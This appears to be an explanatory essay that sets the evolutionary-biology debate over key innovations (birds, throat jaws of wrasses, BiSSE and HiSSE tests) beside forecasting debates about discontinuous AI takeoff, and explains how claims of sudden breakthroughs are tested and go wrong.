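# Key innovations in evolution and the case for discontinuous AI takeoff

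## What do a key innovation and an AI breakthrough have in common?

In evolutionary biology, a key innovation is a new trait thought to have caused a group of organisms to diversify by opening up new ways of life. Biologists have proposed many examples, including wings, the nectar spurs of columbine flowers and an extra cusp on the molars of mammals. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) argue over a claim of the same form: that a single technical breakthrough has produced, or will produce, a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. Biologists have debated such claims since the 1940s, so they have had more time to learn how the claims go wrong.

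### Birds and crocodiles

An evolutionary tree shows which species descend from which. At each fork, one lineage splits in two. An ancestor and all its descendants form a clade, and the two clades that start at the same fork are called sisters. Sister clades are equally old, so if one has been more successful, the reason cannot be that it had more time.

Birds and crocodiles are convenient to compare. *Environmental drivers of body size evolution in crocodile-line archosaurs* dates the split between their lines to the Early Triassic, roughly 250 million years ago. The bird line also includes the extinct dinosaurs and the pterosaurs, but birds are its only survivors. *Decoupling speciation and extinction reveals both abiotic and biotic drivers* (Payne, Mannion and colleagues, 2023) gives totals of about 11,000 living bird species and 25 to 27 living crocodylian species.

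Biologists describe such a contrast with the net diversification rate, which *The Evolving Theory of Evolutionary Radiations* (Simões, Breitkreuz and colleagues, 2016) defines as a clade's speciation rate minus its extinction rate. A line that starts from one species and grows at a constant net rate *r* has *N* = *e^(rt)* species after time *t*, so *r* = ln(*N*)/*t*. Over 250 million years, the rate is about 0.037 per million years for the bird line and 0.013 for the crocodile line. The bird line's rate is not quite three times as high, but compounded over that period it produces more than 400 times as many species.

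But the average obscures much of the crocodile line's history. Its fossil record has yielded more than 700 extinct species, including heavily armoured plant-eaters and fully marine forms. The line produced many species, but most of them died out. Payne and colleagues remark that biologists have documented many such lopsided pairs but do not understand well how they arise.

Biologists call it a radiation when one lineage spreads into many species or ways of life, often in a short time. The first explanation that comes to mind for the radiation of birds is that they can fly.

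### How the term changed its meaning

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson developed a theory for this kind of explanation. He thought that lineages diversify within adaptive zones, which are broad ways of making a living. *Diversification in evolutionary arenas* summarises his view that a lineage could enter a new zone by evolving a new trait, but also through a change of climate or the appearance of a new landscape, such as a volcanic island. Givnish (2015) credits Simpson's 1953 work with the idea that a trait such as wings opens a zone, which the descendants then divide among themselves. The ornithologist Alden Miller had already introduced the word "key" in 1949, for adjustments in anatomy and physiology that he thought "essential to the origin of new major groups", a phrase that does not require the new groups to multiply quickly.

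*In 'hot' pursuit* (Biswas, Ghosh and Agashe, 2025) describes how biologists later extended the term "key innovation" from traits that carry a clade into new adaptive zones to traits that increase the rate of diversification within it. The newer usage is attractive partly because researchers can estimate a rate from a tree of living species, whereas identifying "a new way of life" takes judgement. But it also makes the label depend on the outcome, so nobody could identify a key innovation on the day it appeared. Wainwright and Price (2016) observe that biologists often call an innovation "key" when it has had a positive effect on later diversification, and that this effect may arrive late, for instance after a competitor dies out, or never.

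In 2017 the evolutionary biologist Daniel Rabosky argued against using the rate of diversification to identify key innovations. On his definition, a key innovation lets a lineage deal with its environment in a fundamentally different way, and as a result raises the total diversification of the parent clade (the larger group to which the lineage belongs) without necessarily raising the rate. For example, a clade of lizards might fill a forest with 100 species. If one lineage then evolves feet that grip bare rock, moves onto the cliffs and slowly reaches 30 species there, the parent clade has 130 species and a habitat it lacked before. Yet the cliff lizards may have formed new species no faster than their closest relatives in the forest, in which case a test for faster branching would not detect the innovation.

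Something close to this happens with real snakes. Most pythons and some boas have heat-sensing pits along their lips. Biswas and colleagues compiled data on 91 species and found that the pits evolved several times and tend to be associated with living in trees and eating warm-blooded prey. Lineages with pits did not diversify faster than those without them. The pits are therefore not a key innovation under the rate definition, but they may well be one under the older, ecological definition, as Biswas and colleagues suggest.

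The rate definition still has defenders. *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, on the group that includes wasps, bees and ants, uses it as a simple first step. If a trait correlates strongly with faster diversification, that is a reason to study the trait more closely. The paper also acknowledges that a missing correlation is harder to interpret, because the increase may come long after the innovation. So two biologists can agree on every fact about a trait and still disagree on whether it was a key innovation, and the same happens with the word "breakthrough" in AI.

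### Takeoff and discontinuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead distinguished a breakthrough within a small group from a continuous acceleration spread more widely, and he expected the latter.

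He also proposed a test based on world economic output rather than the abilities of any machine. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives his wording. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. "Complete" means that the four years must be over before the single year starts. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

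Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years it must grow by about 19% a year, and to double in one, by 100%. The takeoff counts as slow only because the world would first go through an intermediate stage. AI Impacts checked estimates of past world output and found two periods that seem to break the pattern, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of farming.

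The test's obvious weakness is that it measures AI only through its effect on output. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but makes up so little of the economy that output barely responds until AI is close to transforming everything. Such a world could fail Christiano's test even though the technology never made a sudden jump.

Forecasters call a sudden step in the technology itself a discontinuity, and they measure it in years ahead of the previous trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example in which a measure of performance stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but it took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10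 to 100 years "moderate" and longer ones "large".

A discontinuity in this sense is a one-time jump in the level of progress, while an acceleration is a lasting rise in its rate. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes both from progress that is merely fast, since a smooth curve can climb steeply without any break. Suppose a test score starts at zero and rises two points a year, reaching 20 in year 10. In a discontinuity, a new method then adds 20 points overnight, and the score goes on rising two points a year. In an acceleration, the score rises six points a year from year 10 onward, without a jump.

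| Year | Old trend | Jump just after year 10 | Acceleration from year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 11 | 22 | 42 | 26 |
| 15 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 30 | 60 | 80 | 140 |

In year 11 the jump looks bigger than the acceleration. By year 30, the jump still puts the score 20 points above the old trend, as it did on the first day, while the acceleration puts it 80 points above, and that gap is still growing. Someone who measured the score only in years 10 and 15 could not tell the two apart, and AI Impacts' formula would give a ten-year discontinuity for both.

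Rates have sometimes changed in history. For example, AI Impacts found that the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of printing. Rabosky's objection to the rate definition of a key innovation rests on a similar distinction, since his cliff lizards would raise the total number of species without lastingly changing how fast new species form.

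### The shared inference

Both debates rely on the inference that if X appeared and much followed, X was the cause. For example, there are now 11,000 species of bird after feathered wings appeared, and AI became widely used within some years of a new kind of neural network. This inference combines three claims: that there was an abrupt change, that X caused it, and that somebody could have foreseen it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them can be false while the others are true.

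A change is abrupt only relative to an earlier trend, so whether it counts as abrupt can depend on which trend is chosen. Using the usual assumption that progress is linear or exponential, AI Impacts counted eleven discontinuities of between 10 and 100 years of progress in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876. If the trend is instead a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate itself keeps rising, there are none above ten years. In AI, many accounts date the current era from 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest. AI Impacts found that AlexNet's error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend, although that trend rested on just two years of contest results.

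Flight is also a problematic example of abrupt change, because it evolved through a long series of events that only looks like a single event from a distance. Puttick, Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *High Rates of Evolution Preceded the Origin of Birds*, point out that feathers, small bodies and a distinctive wrist bone all appeared long before birds.

Even where a burst of diversification is real, something other than a key innovation may have caused it. Simões and colleagues list radiations that resulted from mountains and islands splitting populations, or from shifts in climate, and clades that grew rich in species only because fewer of them went extinct. They note that geography helped drive the diversification of Galápagos finches and African cichlid fishes, which biologists have traditionally explained by adaptation. New traits and bursts can also occur without each other. *Approaches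 to Macroevolution* gives flamingos and anteaters as examples of animals with striking new anatomy but few species, and adds that some diversifications involve no recognisable novelty.

The dates for birds give reason to doubt that flight alone explains their success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Chromosomic Evolution in the Class Aves* places their origin about 150 million years ago. Payne and colleagues date the rapid radiation of modern birds to after the mass extinction 66 million years ago, which would put more than 80 million years between the first birds and the success that people credit to flight. *New fossils imply a deeper origin of modern birds in the Mesozoic* instead puts the main burst before the extinction, when flowering plants and pollinating insects were also spreading. Flight could still be a necessary part of the explanation on either dating. But the later date introduces the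 sudden absence of competitors as a rival cause, and the earlier date introduces a new supply of food and habitat.

Key innovations are also hard to recognize in advance. Payne and colleagues find that the freshwater members of the crocodile line reached a peak of diversity in the Late Jurassic and Early Cretaceous, at about the time the first birds appear. Birds now have 11,000 species and the crocodile line about 26, but an observer at that time would have had no good reason to expect birds to become the more diverse line. In a 2026 interview, Nautilus' *Where Does Novelty Come From?*, the palaeobiologist Douglas Erwin uses "potentiation" for earlier changes that make a later innovation possible without showing much effect themselves. Asked whether anyone can identify such changes before the novelty arrives, he answered no. This is less of a problem for biologists, who can study a radiation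 after it has happened, than for people forecasting AI takeoff, who need to recognize such changes beforehand.

### How far the two fields have met

The debates over key innovations and AI breakthroughs share a logic, but they draw on different cases, so a result from one is not a measurement in the other. Writers on takeoff do appeal to evolution, but mostly to a single case, the rise of humans from apes with broadly similar brains. AI Impacts looked for precedents in ships, explosives and economic output, not in the fossil record. The biologists who argue over what makes an innovation "key" mostly argue about snakes, wasps and fishes.

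Erwin comes closest to connecting them. His book *The Origins of the New* applies one framework, which separates novelty from innovation, to both living things and human culture, though he doubts that any single equation governs both. When Nautilus asked him about AI, he said that replacing programmers and changing how people search the web did not strike him as truly novel in the way some pundits suggest. Other aspects of AI seemed to him to be opening up possibilities nobody could have anticipated and doing things that could not have been done before, but he qualified this by saying, "I don't understand enough about it to know whether that's really true."

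## How can biologists tell whether a trait caused a radiation?

Biologists cannot rerun evolution to see how birds would have diversified without wings, so they compare groups that evolved a trait with groups that did not. Since the late 1980s, they have developed increasingly elaborate statistical tests for these comparisons. Most of the later tests correct a fault in an earlier one, but several have turned out to have serious faults too.

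### Comparing sister clades

The simplest test compares the number of species in a clade that has the trait with the number in its sister clade, which lacks it. Because sister clades are equally old, any difference must come from different rates of speciation or extinction, or from chance, and chance can produce larger differences than most people expect.

Suppose that species in both clades split at the same average rate. Each clade starts with one species. The third species to appear is equally likely to belong to either clade, so the count becomes 2–1 or 1–2. After 2–1, the fourth species has a two-in-three chance of appearing in the larger clade, which has twice as many species that could split. Working through the possibilities gives a chance of one third each for 3–1, 2–2 and 1–3. The same thing happens at every later step, because a clade that gets ahead by luck has more species to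 grow from. As a result, all *n* − 1 ways of dividing *n* species between the two clades are equally likely, and this remains true if species also die out at the same rate on both sides. In *n* − *r* of those divisions the clade with the trait has at least *r* species, so the chance of such an outcome is

*P* = (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1)

If the clade with the trait has 900 species and its sister has 100, *P* is 100/999, or about 0.10. Even if the trait had no effect, the clade with it would have a majority at least this large in about one pair out of ten. Goudet (1999), in *An Improved Procedure for Testing the Effects of Key Innovations*, concludes that comparing a single pair of sister clades cannot show that a trait is a key innovation.

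Birds outnumber crocodylians by about 11,000 to 26, for which the formula gives a probability of roughly 0.002, so equal rates are a poor explanation for this pair. But the result does not show whether flight or something else that changed on the way to birds caused the difference. People also discuss this pair because its imbalance is so striking, and among a few hundred large pairs of clades, one or two should be this uneven even if rates never differed.

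Repeated origins are much more informative than a single one. If a trait has no effect, the clade that has it should be the larger of its pair about half the time, ignoring ties. The chance that it is larger in all six of six independent pairs is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 0.016, however narrow the margins. Six wins of 12 species to 10 are therefore better evidence than one win of 900 to 100. If the biologist would have been equally interested in a trait that made clades smaller, the probability doubles to 1/32, which is still below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Five wins out of five would give 1/16, which is above the threshold, so Rabosky and Goldberg (2015), in *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation*, put the minimum at six origins. They trace the method to a 1988 study of insects, in which the plant-eating clade was larger in 11 of 13 pairs.

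Repeated origins of a trait also help biologists tell whether it caused a radiation. Ng and Smith point out in *How traits shape trees* (2014) that a trait that appears in many lineages appears against many different backgrounds. A rival explanation that works for one origin, such as a new mountain range, is unlikely to apply to all of them.

Counting wins wastes information, however, because a win by two species counts as much as a win by 800. In 1993 the biologists Joseph Slowinski and Craig Guyer tried to use the margins too, by calculating *P* for each pair and combining the results with a standard formula. Goudet showed that this method can mislead when some pairs strongly favour the trait and others strongly count against it. If one pair is split 999 to 1 in favour of the trait and another 999 to 1 against it, the evidence cancels out. Yet the *P* values are 0.001 and 1, which the formula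 combines into 0.008, apparently strong evidence that the trait increases diversity. Testing whether the trait reduces diversity also gives 0.008. Goudet reanalysed eleven published data sets and found extremes in both directions in seven. In four of those seven, the benefit was significant under the combined test but not under his replacement. In *slowinskiguyer.test.Rd*, the manual page for a software version of the older test, Paradis now describes the test as having "mainly a historical interest".

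Even a simple count of how often the clade with the trait has more species than its sister is biased. Käfer and Mousset showed in *Standard Sister Clade Comparison Fails when Testing Derived Character States* (2014) that a clade with a newly evolved trait should have fewer species than its sister if the trait has no effect on diversification. A trait takes time to appear, and all members of a clade can inherit it only if it arises before the clade's first surviving split, so the comparison tends to select clades that began splitting late. If the clade with the new trait had more species in six out of six comparisons, that would therefore be somewhat stronger evidence for the trait's effect than 1/64 suggests.

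Biologists can also wrongly credit a trait with causing a radiation. If lineages gain a trait more readily than they lose it, the trait can become common without speeding up diversification. Species counts cannot distinguish this from a real effect on diversification. They also cannot show whether a trait increased speciation or reduced extinction, and they are poorly suited to clades in which only some species have the trait.

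### Modelling the whole tree

Maddison, Midford and Otto (2007), in *Estimating a Binary Character's Effect on Speciation and Extinction*, proposed to estimate all of these processes at once from every branch of the tree. Their model, BiSSE (binary-state speciation and extinction), puts each species in state 1 if it has the trait and state 0 if it lacks it. Each state has its own speciation rate, λ, and its own extinction rate, μ. Two more rates describe how often lineages gain the trait (*q*₀₁) and lose it (*q*₁₀). On average, the number of species with the trait, *n*₁, then changes as follows:

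d*n*₁/d*t* = (λ₁ − μ₁)*n*₁ + *q*₀₁*n*₀ − *q*₁₀*n*₁

The first term is net diversification among species that have the trait. The second adds species that gain it, and the third removes species that lose it. Suppose both states diversify equally fast but lineages gain the trait nine times as readily as they lose it. Eventually 90% of species will have it. A biologist using BiSSE could in principle attribute the trait's abundance to the high rate of gain, *q*₀₁, while one who looked only at the number of species in each state might call it a key innovation.

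To estimate the six rates, the method calculates how probable the observed tree would be under any given set of them. It starts from living species, whose states are known, and works back towards the root in tiny steps. At each step it adds up the events that could have led to the observed branches. Perhaps nothing happened. Perhaps the lineage changed state. Or perhaps it split, and one of the two new lineages later died out, so that the split left no mark on a tree of living species. For a lineage without the trait, this gives

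d*D*₀/d*t* = −(λ₀ + μ₀ + *q*₀₁)*D*₀ + *q*₀₁*D*₁ + 2λ₀*E*₀*D*₀

Here *t* runs backwards from the present. *D*₀ is the probability that a lineage in state 0 at that time would produce exactly the descendants in the tree, *D*₁ is the same for state 1, and *E*₀ is the probability that a lineage in state 0 leaves no living descendants. The last term covers the invisible splits, and it has a factor of two because either new lineage could be the one that died out. Where two branches meet, the method multiplies their probabilities by each other and by the speciation rate. At the root this gives a single likelihood for the whole tree, and a computer searches for the rates that maximize it.

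To test a trait, a biologist fits the model twice, once with separate speciation rates, λ₀ and λ₁, and once with the two rates forced to be equal. If the equal-rate version fits much worse, the biologist concludes that the speciation rate depends on the trait. By 2015, hundreds of studies had used BiSSE or a related model.

### Whales, and the length of names

Rabosky and Goldberg first applied the method in the usual way to a tree of 87 whale species. They classed the 73 species with size data as large if their average adult length was above the median of 3.52 metres, and small otherwise. The BiSSE analysis associated small size with faster speciation, with a *P* value of 0.02.

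They then replaced body size with simulated traits designed to have no effect on speciation or extinction, generating 100 on the same whale tree at each of four speeds of evolution. A sound test should report an effect for about 5% of such traits at the usual significance threshold. BiSSE reported one for more than 77%, and for 58% it rejected equal rates with a *P* value below 0.001. As a control, they repeated the exercise on simulated trees of the same size in which all lineages split at one constant rate. The error rate on those trees was exactly 5%, so the excess false positives came from the shape of the real tree.

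The problem extends beyond whales. Rabosky and Goldberg took 186 subtrees of 200 to 500 species each from large published trees of birds, fishes, amphibians and scaled reptiles, and simulated 7,440 trait histories on them. BiSSE detected a significant effect in 61.5% of these histories. They also tested the number of letters in each species' Latin name, a real trait that has no plausible effect on speciation. In each of the four groups, name length was significantly associated with speciation in more than 69% of subtrees, and among fishes in 60 out of 61.

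With error rates this high, a positive result is weak evidence that a trait affects speciation. Suppose that one candidate trait in five does, and that the test detects 99% of those, as it did for one strong effect in Rabosky and Goldberg's simulations. If the test also flags 61.5% of the traits that have no effect, fewer than three in ten of its positive results will be correct. At the nominal error rate of 5%, more than eight in ten would be correct.

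Part of the explanation is that the standard test compares only two hypotheses, that the speciation rate is the same across the whole evolutionary tree or that it depends on the trait under study. In real trees, the rate usually varies. Dolphins, for example, diversified faster than other whales. The constant-rate hypothesis therefore fits badly, and the test can favor the trait-dependent one for almost any trait that is more common among dolphins, whatever caused their faster diversification.

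Rabosky and Goldberg reproduced this effect on simulated trees where a different trait controlled the speciation rate. Slowly evolving neutral traits gave false positives 18% to 45% of the time. They also found a more basic fault in BiSSE, which detected a weaker real effect in 77% of trees where the causal trait had changed rarely, but in only 42% of trees where it had changed often. Repeated origins strengthen a sister-clade test, but BiSSE's power depends on the total length of the branches over which the association holds, so one old change with thousands of descendants can count for more than several independent ones.

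Chance overlap with a burst cannot fully explain the errors. A trait that switches back and forth quickly should be spread evenly over the tree, yet such traits caused the most errors on the real trees, though few on the simulated ones. When Rabosky and Goldberg shuffled the states among the whales at random, all 1,000 shuffles gave a significant result. They suspect that when a trait changes very quickly, the living species provide little information about their ancestors' states, so the model can assign the "fast" state to whichever parts of the tree grew fast, but they say they have no complete explanation.

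They offer two precautions. One is to simulate neutral traits on the same tree and check that the real trait has a stronger effect than they do. Ebersbach, Schnitzler and colleagues (2017) did this in *Evolutionary radiations in the species-rich mountain genus Saxifraga L* for two traits of alpine plants, which seemed to have no effect across the genus but a strong one within part of it. The other is to test the same trait in many separate clades and see whether its effect keeps the same direction, which restores the replication that the sister-clade method provides.

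### Hidden traits

In 2016 the biologists Jeremy Beaulieu and Brian O'Meara replied with a fairer comparison. Their method, HiSSE (hidden-state speciation and extinction), adds a hypothetical, unobserved trait to represent whatever else may have affected diversification. If this hidden trait has states A and B, a species can have any of four combinations of the observed and hidden traits, each with its own speciation and extinction rates. The table uses made-up speciation rates to show what the competing models allow.

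| Model | Trait absent, hidden A | Trait absent, hidden B | Trait present, hidden A | Trait present, hidden B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rates depend on the trait (BiSSE) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rates depend only on the hidden trait | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Rates depend on both (full HiSSE) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The third row is the important addition because it allows for dolphins having diversified quickly for an unknown reason, without attributing this to their body size or the length of their names. A trait now has to explain the tree better than an unknown cause does, which is much harder than explaining it better than the assumption that diversification rates never changed. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, consider the change a real improvement because it compares the trait with a plausible alternative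 instead of a biologically unrealistic one.

The method works only as well as the hidden trait can imitate the real causes. Rabosky and Goldberg had already tested a hidden trait of this kind in preliminary work. It reduced the false signals from neutral traits on simulated trees, where speciation rates changed in jumps that descendants inherited, but it didn't reduce them enough on real trees. Speciation among dolphins, for instance, seems to have slowed over time, and a switch between two fixed rates describes a gradual decline only crudely.

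The results can also be hard to interpret. In *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, the study of wasps, bees and ants, the best-supported HiSSE model was one in which the narrow wasp waist affects diversification together with a hidden trait. The researchers still concluded that there was no evidence that the waist had an immediate effect, because the hidden trait seemed to drive most of the pattern and two other methods found no change in diversification rate where the waist first appeared.

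Those other methods first search the tree for places where the rate changed, and the biologist then checks whether a trait arose there. *Automatic Detection of Key Innovations, Rate Shifts, and Diversity-Dependence on Phylogenetic Trees* (Rabosky, 2014) introduced one of them, called BAMM. It keeps biologists from looking only where a favourite trait evolved. But other tests can still mislead on a tree where BAMM finds no rate changes. In bird subtrees where BAMM had found little sign of rate variation, BiSSE still gave false positives in 25% to 55% of simulations.

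### Traits that arose once

Accounting for hidden traits does not provide more independent cases when a trait evolved only once. Every living mammal species descends from an ancestor that produced milk and also had hair and a distinctive set of ear bones. If mammals have diversified faster than some other group, the thousands of species that share these traits and the faster rate count as one case, because they inherited the traits from the same ancestor. Biologists therefore cannot use the tree to separate the effect of milk from the effect of hair. Ng and Smith give the flower and the vertebrate jaw as further examples of supposed key innovations that seem to have evolved only once.

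In 2015, Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed that widely used tests for associations between traits treat related species as independent trials, an error they called pseudoreplication. Counting a trait's separate origins avoids this error but leaves fewer data points. If the trait arose only once, the simple sign test can never give a *P* value below 1/2, because a single origin is equivalent to one coin toss.

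Flight has evolved too few times to provide strong evidence. Among living animals, it evolved in insects, birds and bats. Even if the flyers outnumbered their sister clade in all three cases, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1/8. Pterosaurs also flew, but they left no living descendants to count. For feathered wings in particular, birds are the only case. Losses of a trait can supply extra cases, and several groups of birds have lost flight. But the effect of losing flight in an animal that is already a bird may not mirror the effect of gaining it in its ancestors.

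Uyeda and colleagues argue that single events cause problems for nearly every method of comparing species, including methods that biologists adopted to account for shared ancestry. They simulated two traits that evolved independently, then made both jump at random on the branch leading to one of two clades. Even after the standard corrections, the traits still tended to appear related, and larger jumps made this more frequent.

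Biologists can test whether one trait influenced another by comparing that explanation with a rival model in which each trait shifted once, for its own reasons, on the same branch. The two explanations make different predictions. Suppose one clade of fishes lives deeper than its sister clade and has larger bodies. If depth favours size, deeper-living species should also tend to be larger within each clade. But if both traits changed independently on the same ancient branch, a fish's depth should provide no information about its size beyond what its clade already provides. The test fails for a trait that appeared once and has stayed the same ever since, because the trait doesn't vary within a clade. Many of the most famous innovations are close to this case.

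### Different histories behind the same tree

The methods so far assume that past rates can be recovered from a tree of living species, but in 2020 Stilianos Louca and Matthew Pennell showed that they often can't. *Pulled Diversification Rates, Lineages-Through-Time Plots, and Modern Macroevolutionary Modeling* (Helmstetter, Glemin and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem for biologists who use such methods but don't develop them.

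If speciation and extinction rates never change, biologists can estimate both from an evolutionary tree of living species. For example, if the speciation rate is 0.3 per million years and the extinction rate is 0.2, the number of lineages with living descendants grows at the net rate of 0.1 through most of the past, since most new lineages eventually die out. Close to the present, the growth rate rises towards 0.3 because recent lineages have not had time to go extinct. Subtracting the earlier growth rate from the later one gives the extinction rate of 0.2.

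If speciation and extinction rates have changed over time, biologists can't recover their histories from the growth curve of lineages in an evolutionary tree of living species. The slope near the present gives today's speciation rate, but not earlier rates. Almost any history of extinction can be paired with a history of speciation that produces the same expected curve. A slowdown in the curve, for example, could mean that fewer species were forming or that more were dying out. Louca and Pennell call a set of histories that the curve can't distinguish a congruence class, and each class has infinitely many members.

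Helmstetter and colleagues compare this to solving the equation 2*x* + *y* = 7. The values *x* = 1 and *y* = 5 fit, as do *x* = 2, *y* = 3 and infinitely many other pairs. A second equation, 3*x* + 2*y* = 12, leaves only *x* = 2 and *y* = 3. More living species would not supply that second equation, because even a perfect tree of them leaves the ambiguity. Another kind of information might, most obviously fossils. Biologists could hardly tell from a tree of the 26 or so living crocodylians alone that the lineage once included more than 700 species that are now extinct.

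Some biologists concluded from Louca and Pennell's proof that nobody should estimate these rates from trees of living species. Helmstetter and colleagues disagree, because in practice researchers compare a few specific hypotheses, which are unlikely to fall into the same congruence class. The proof also covers only models in which all lineages alive at a given moment share the same rates, whereas BiSSE and HiSSE let rates differ between lineages. It therefore does not refute a finding that one clade diversified faster than another, but it does weaken any detailed account of when the rates changed and of whether a trait increased speciation or reduced extinction.

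### Whether rates should be the test at all

In 2017, Rabosky went further and argued against using diversification rates to identify key innovations, three years after he had introduced BAMM in a paper with "detection of key innovations" in its title. He argued that the branching pattern of a tree contains little information about the processes that produced it, and that the older theory of adaptive zones does not predict that a clade with a key innovation will diversify faster than its living sister clade.

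The second reason would apply even to a perfect tree. Suppose a lineage enters a new zone, fills it with 30 species within five million years and then stops growing. After 50 million years, its average rate is ln(30)/50, or about 0.07 per million years, although the rate during the burst was ten times as high. Its sister clade, in an older and larger zone, may have reached 100 species in the same time, for an average of 0.09. The clade with the innovation then has the lower rate, because the species counts reflect how much room each zone had. Mountains and islands can cause the reverse error by multiplying species that live in much the same way. So a higher rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a key innovation in Rabosky's sense.

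He would rather use trees to find where a lineage moved into a very different part of the range of possible bodies and ways of life. That fits the original idea better, but someone has to decide how large a difference counts. His definition also requires that the parent clade's total diversity rise. To check this, biologists have to estimate how many species the clade would have had without the innovation, and no tree shows that either.

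The Hymenoptera study uses the rate test only as a first step and accepts most of the objections to it. The researchers agree that a trait which arose once, or early in a group's history, is hard to test both statistically and conceptually, and that extinction rates are hard to estimate from trees. They therefore ran several methods on alternative versions of the tree and gave most weight to results on which the methods agreed. For future work, they recommend looking for fossils that improve the dates and breaking a complex trait such as the stinger into its working parts to see which part came with a change of rate.

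This is a reasonable way to choose which traits to study further, provided that the test discards most of the irrelevant ones. Plain BiSSE does not do so on real trees, where it lets through three fifths of all neutral traits. A test that includes hidden traits or requires repeated origins works better, though it would still miss the cliff lizards and any trait whose effect came late.

### Asking for a mechanism as well

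In 1995, long before most of these methods existed, the biologists Stephen Heard and David Hauser argued that a convincing case for a key innovation needs both a comparative test and evidence of the ecological mechanism by which the trait would increase diversity.

They grouped the possible mechanisms into three classes. A trait may let a lineage invade a new adaptive zone, make the organisms that have it fitter so that their clade replaces another, or make populations more likely to specialise in how they live or reproduce. Each mechanism should leave a different pattern. If one clade replaced another, for example, the fossil record should show one declining as the other spread, whereas a lineage that entered an empty zone need not have displaced another. A trait that encourages specialisation should keep leading to new species wherever it evolves, even in places with no empty zone to fill.

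If milk, hair and ear bones all arose on the same branch of the evolutionary tree, comparing more species cannot show which contributed most to the radiation. Studies of living mammals can help by showing what each trait does and whether it could plausibly affect how species form or survive. Without a comparative test, though, a good mechanism is only plausible, because almost any conspicuous trait does something useful for the animal that has it. Heard and Hauser reviewed the key innovation hypotheses of their time and found that few were supported by either a comparative test or evidence of a mechanism.

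## What happened when famous key innovations were tested?

Few famous key innovations have proved to be simple causes of a radiation when tested. Several appeared tens of millions of years before the bursts of diversification that biologists had credited to them. Others seem to have increased diversification only in some lineages, or only together with other changes. The evidence for a few is still fairly good.

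### Throat jaws in wrasses and parrotfishes

Most spiny-finned fishes have a second set of jaws in the throat, which process food after the mouth has caught it. In the labrids, a family of about 600 species of wrasses and parrotfishes, these jaws are unusually strong. The two lower bones have fused into one, a sling of muscle connects it to the skull, and a joint lets the upper jaws move against the skull. Because the throat can crush shells and tough plants, the mouth is free to specialise in catching food. Cichlids evolved similar jaws independently, and biologists have long used them to explain why both families have so many species. Parrotfishes later evolved a modified form of these jaws that grinds up algae and dead coral.

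In *Does evolutionary innovation in pharyngeal jaws lead to rapid lineage diversification*, Alfaro, Brock and colleagues (2009) tested three predictions on a dated tree of 131 species. If the throat jaws had set off a radiation, new species should have formed quickly at first and then more slowly as species took up the new ways of feeding. Later accelerations should account for only a small share of the family's species, since otherwise the jaws would not explain most of them. The parrotfish mill should have brought its own acceleration, at or near the origin of the parrotfishes.

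All three failed. Living labrids share an ancestor from about 57 million years ago, and their lineages then multiplied at a roughly constant rate for a long time. Outside two later accelerations, that rate was 0.086 per million years, barely above the average of 0.081 for the larger group of spiny-finned fishes. The two accelerations account for more than half of all labrid species. One was among the julidines, a large group of wrasses, about 30 million years after the throat jaws evolved. The other was in the parrotfish genera *Scarus* and *Chlorurus*, whose common ancestor lived about 9 million years ago, long after parrotfishes began to split about 28 million years ago. Alfaro and colleagues doubt that heavy extinction erased the signs of an early burst, because the evolutionary trees of other marine fishes of similar age still show such bursts.

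They also ran BiSSE, the test that compares speciation rates in species with and without a trait. At first it strongly supported the idea that the mill increased speciation, but the effect disappeared when they left out *Scarus* and *Chlorurus*.

| Trait tested | Speciation rate without it (per million years) | Speciation rate with it (per million years) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrotfish mill, all species | 0.059 | 0.234 | Yes |
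| Parrotfish mill, without *Scarus* and *Chlorurus* | 0.057 | 0.053 | No |
| Extreme colour difference between the sexes | 0.056 | 0.281 | Yes |

The acceleration that had been credited to the mill took place in one young branch of the parrotfishes. Males and females in that branch differ strikingly in colour, and the males defend territories and harems, so Alfaro and colleagues suggest that competition for mates drove speciation. The model in the third row of the table fits the data better than the one in the first, but this is weak evidence that colour mattered. The researchers classed every species of *Scarus* and *Chlorurus* as having the trait and every other labrid as lacking it, so any trait that arose on that one branch would have fitted equally well. The data also can't rule out a small effect of the mill, because only 27 of the 96 parrotfish species lie outside those two genera.

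The largest acceleration in cichlid diversification also came long after their throat jaws evolved. It produced about 1,800 species in East Africa within the last 2.4 million years.

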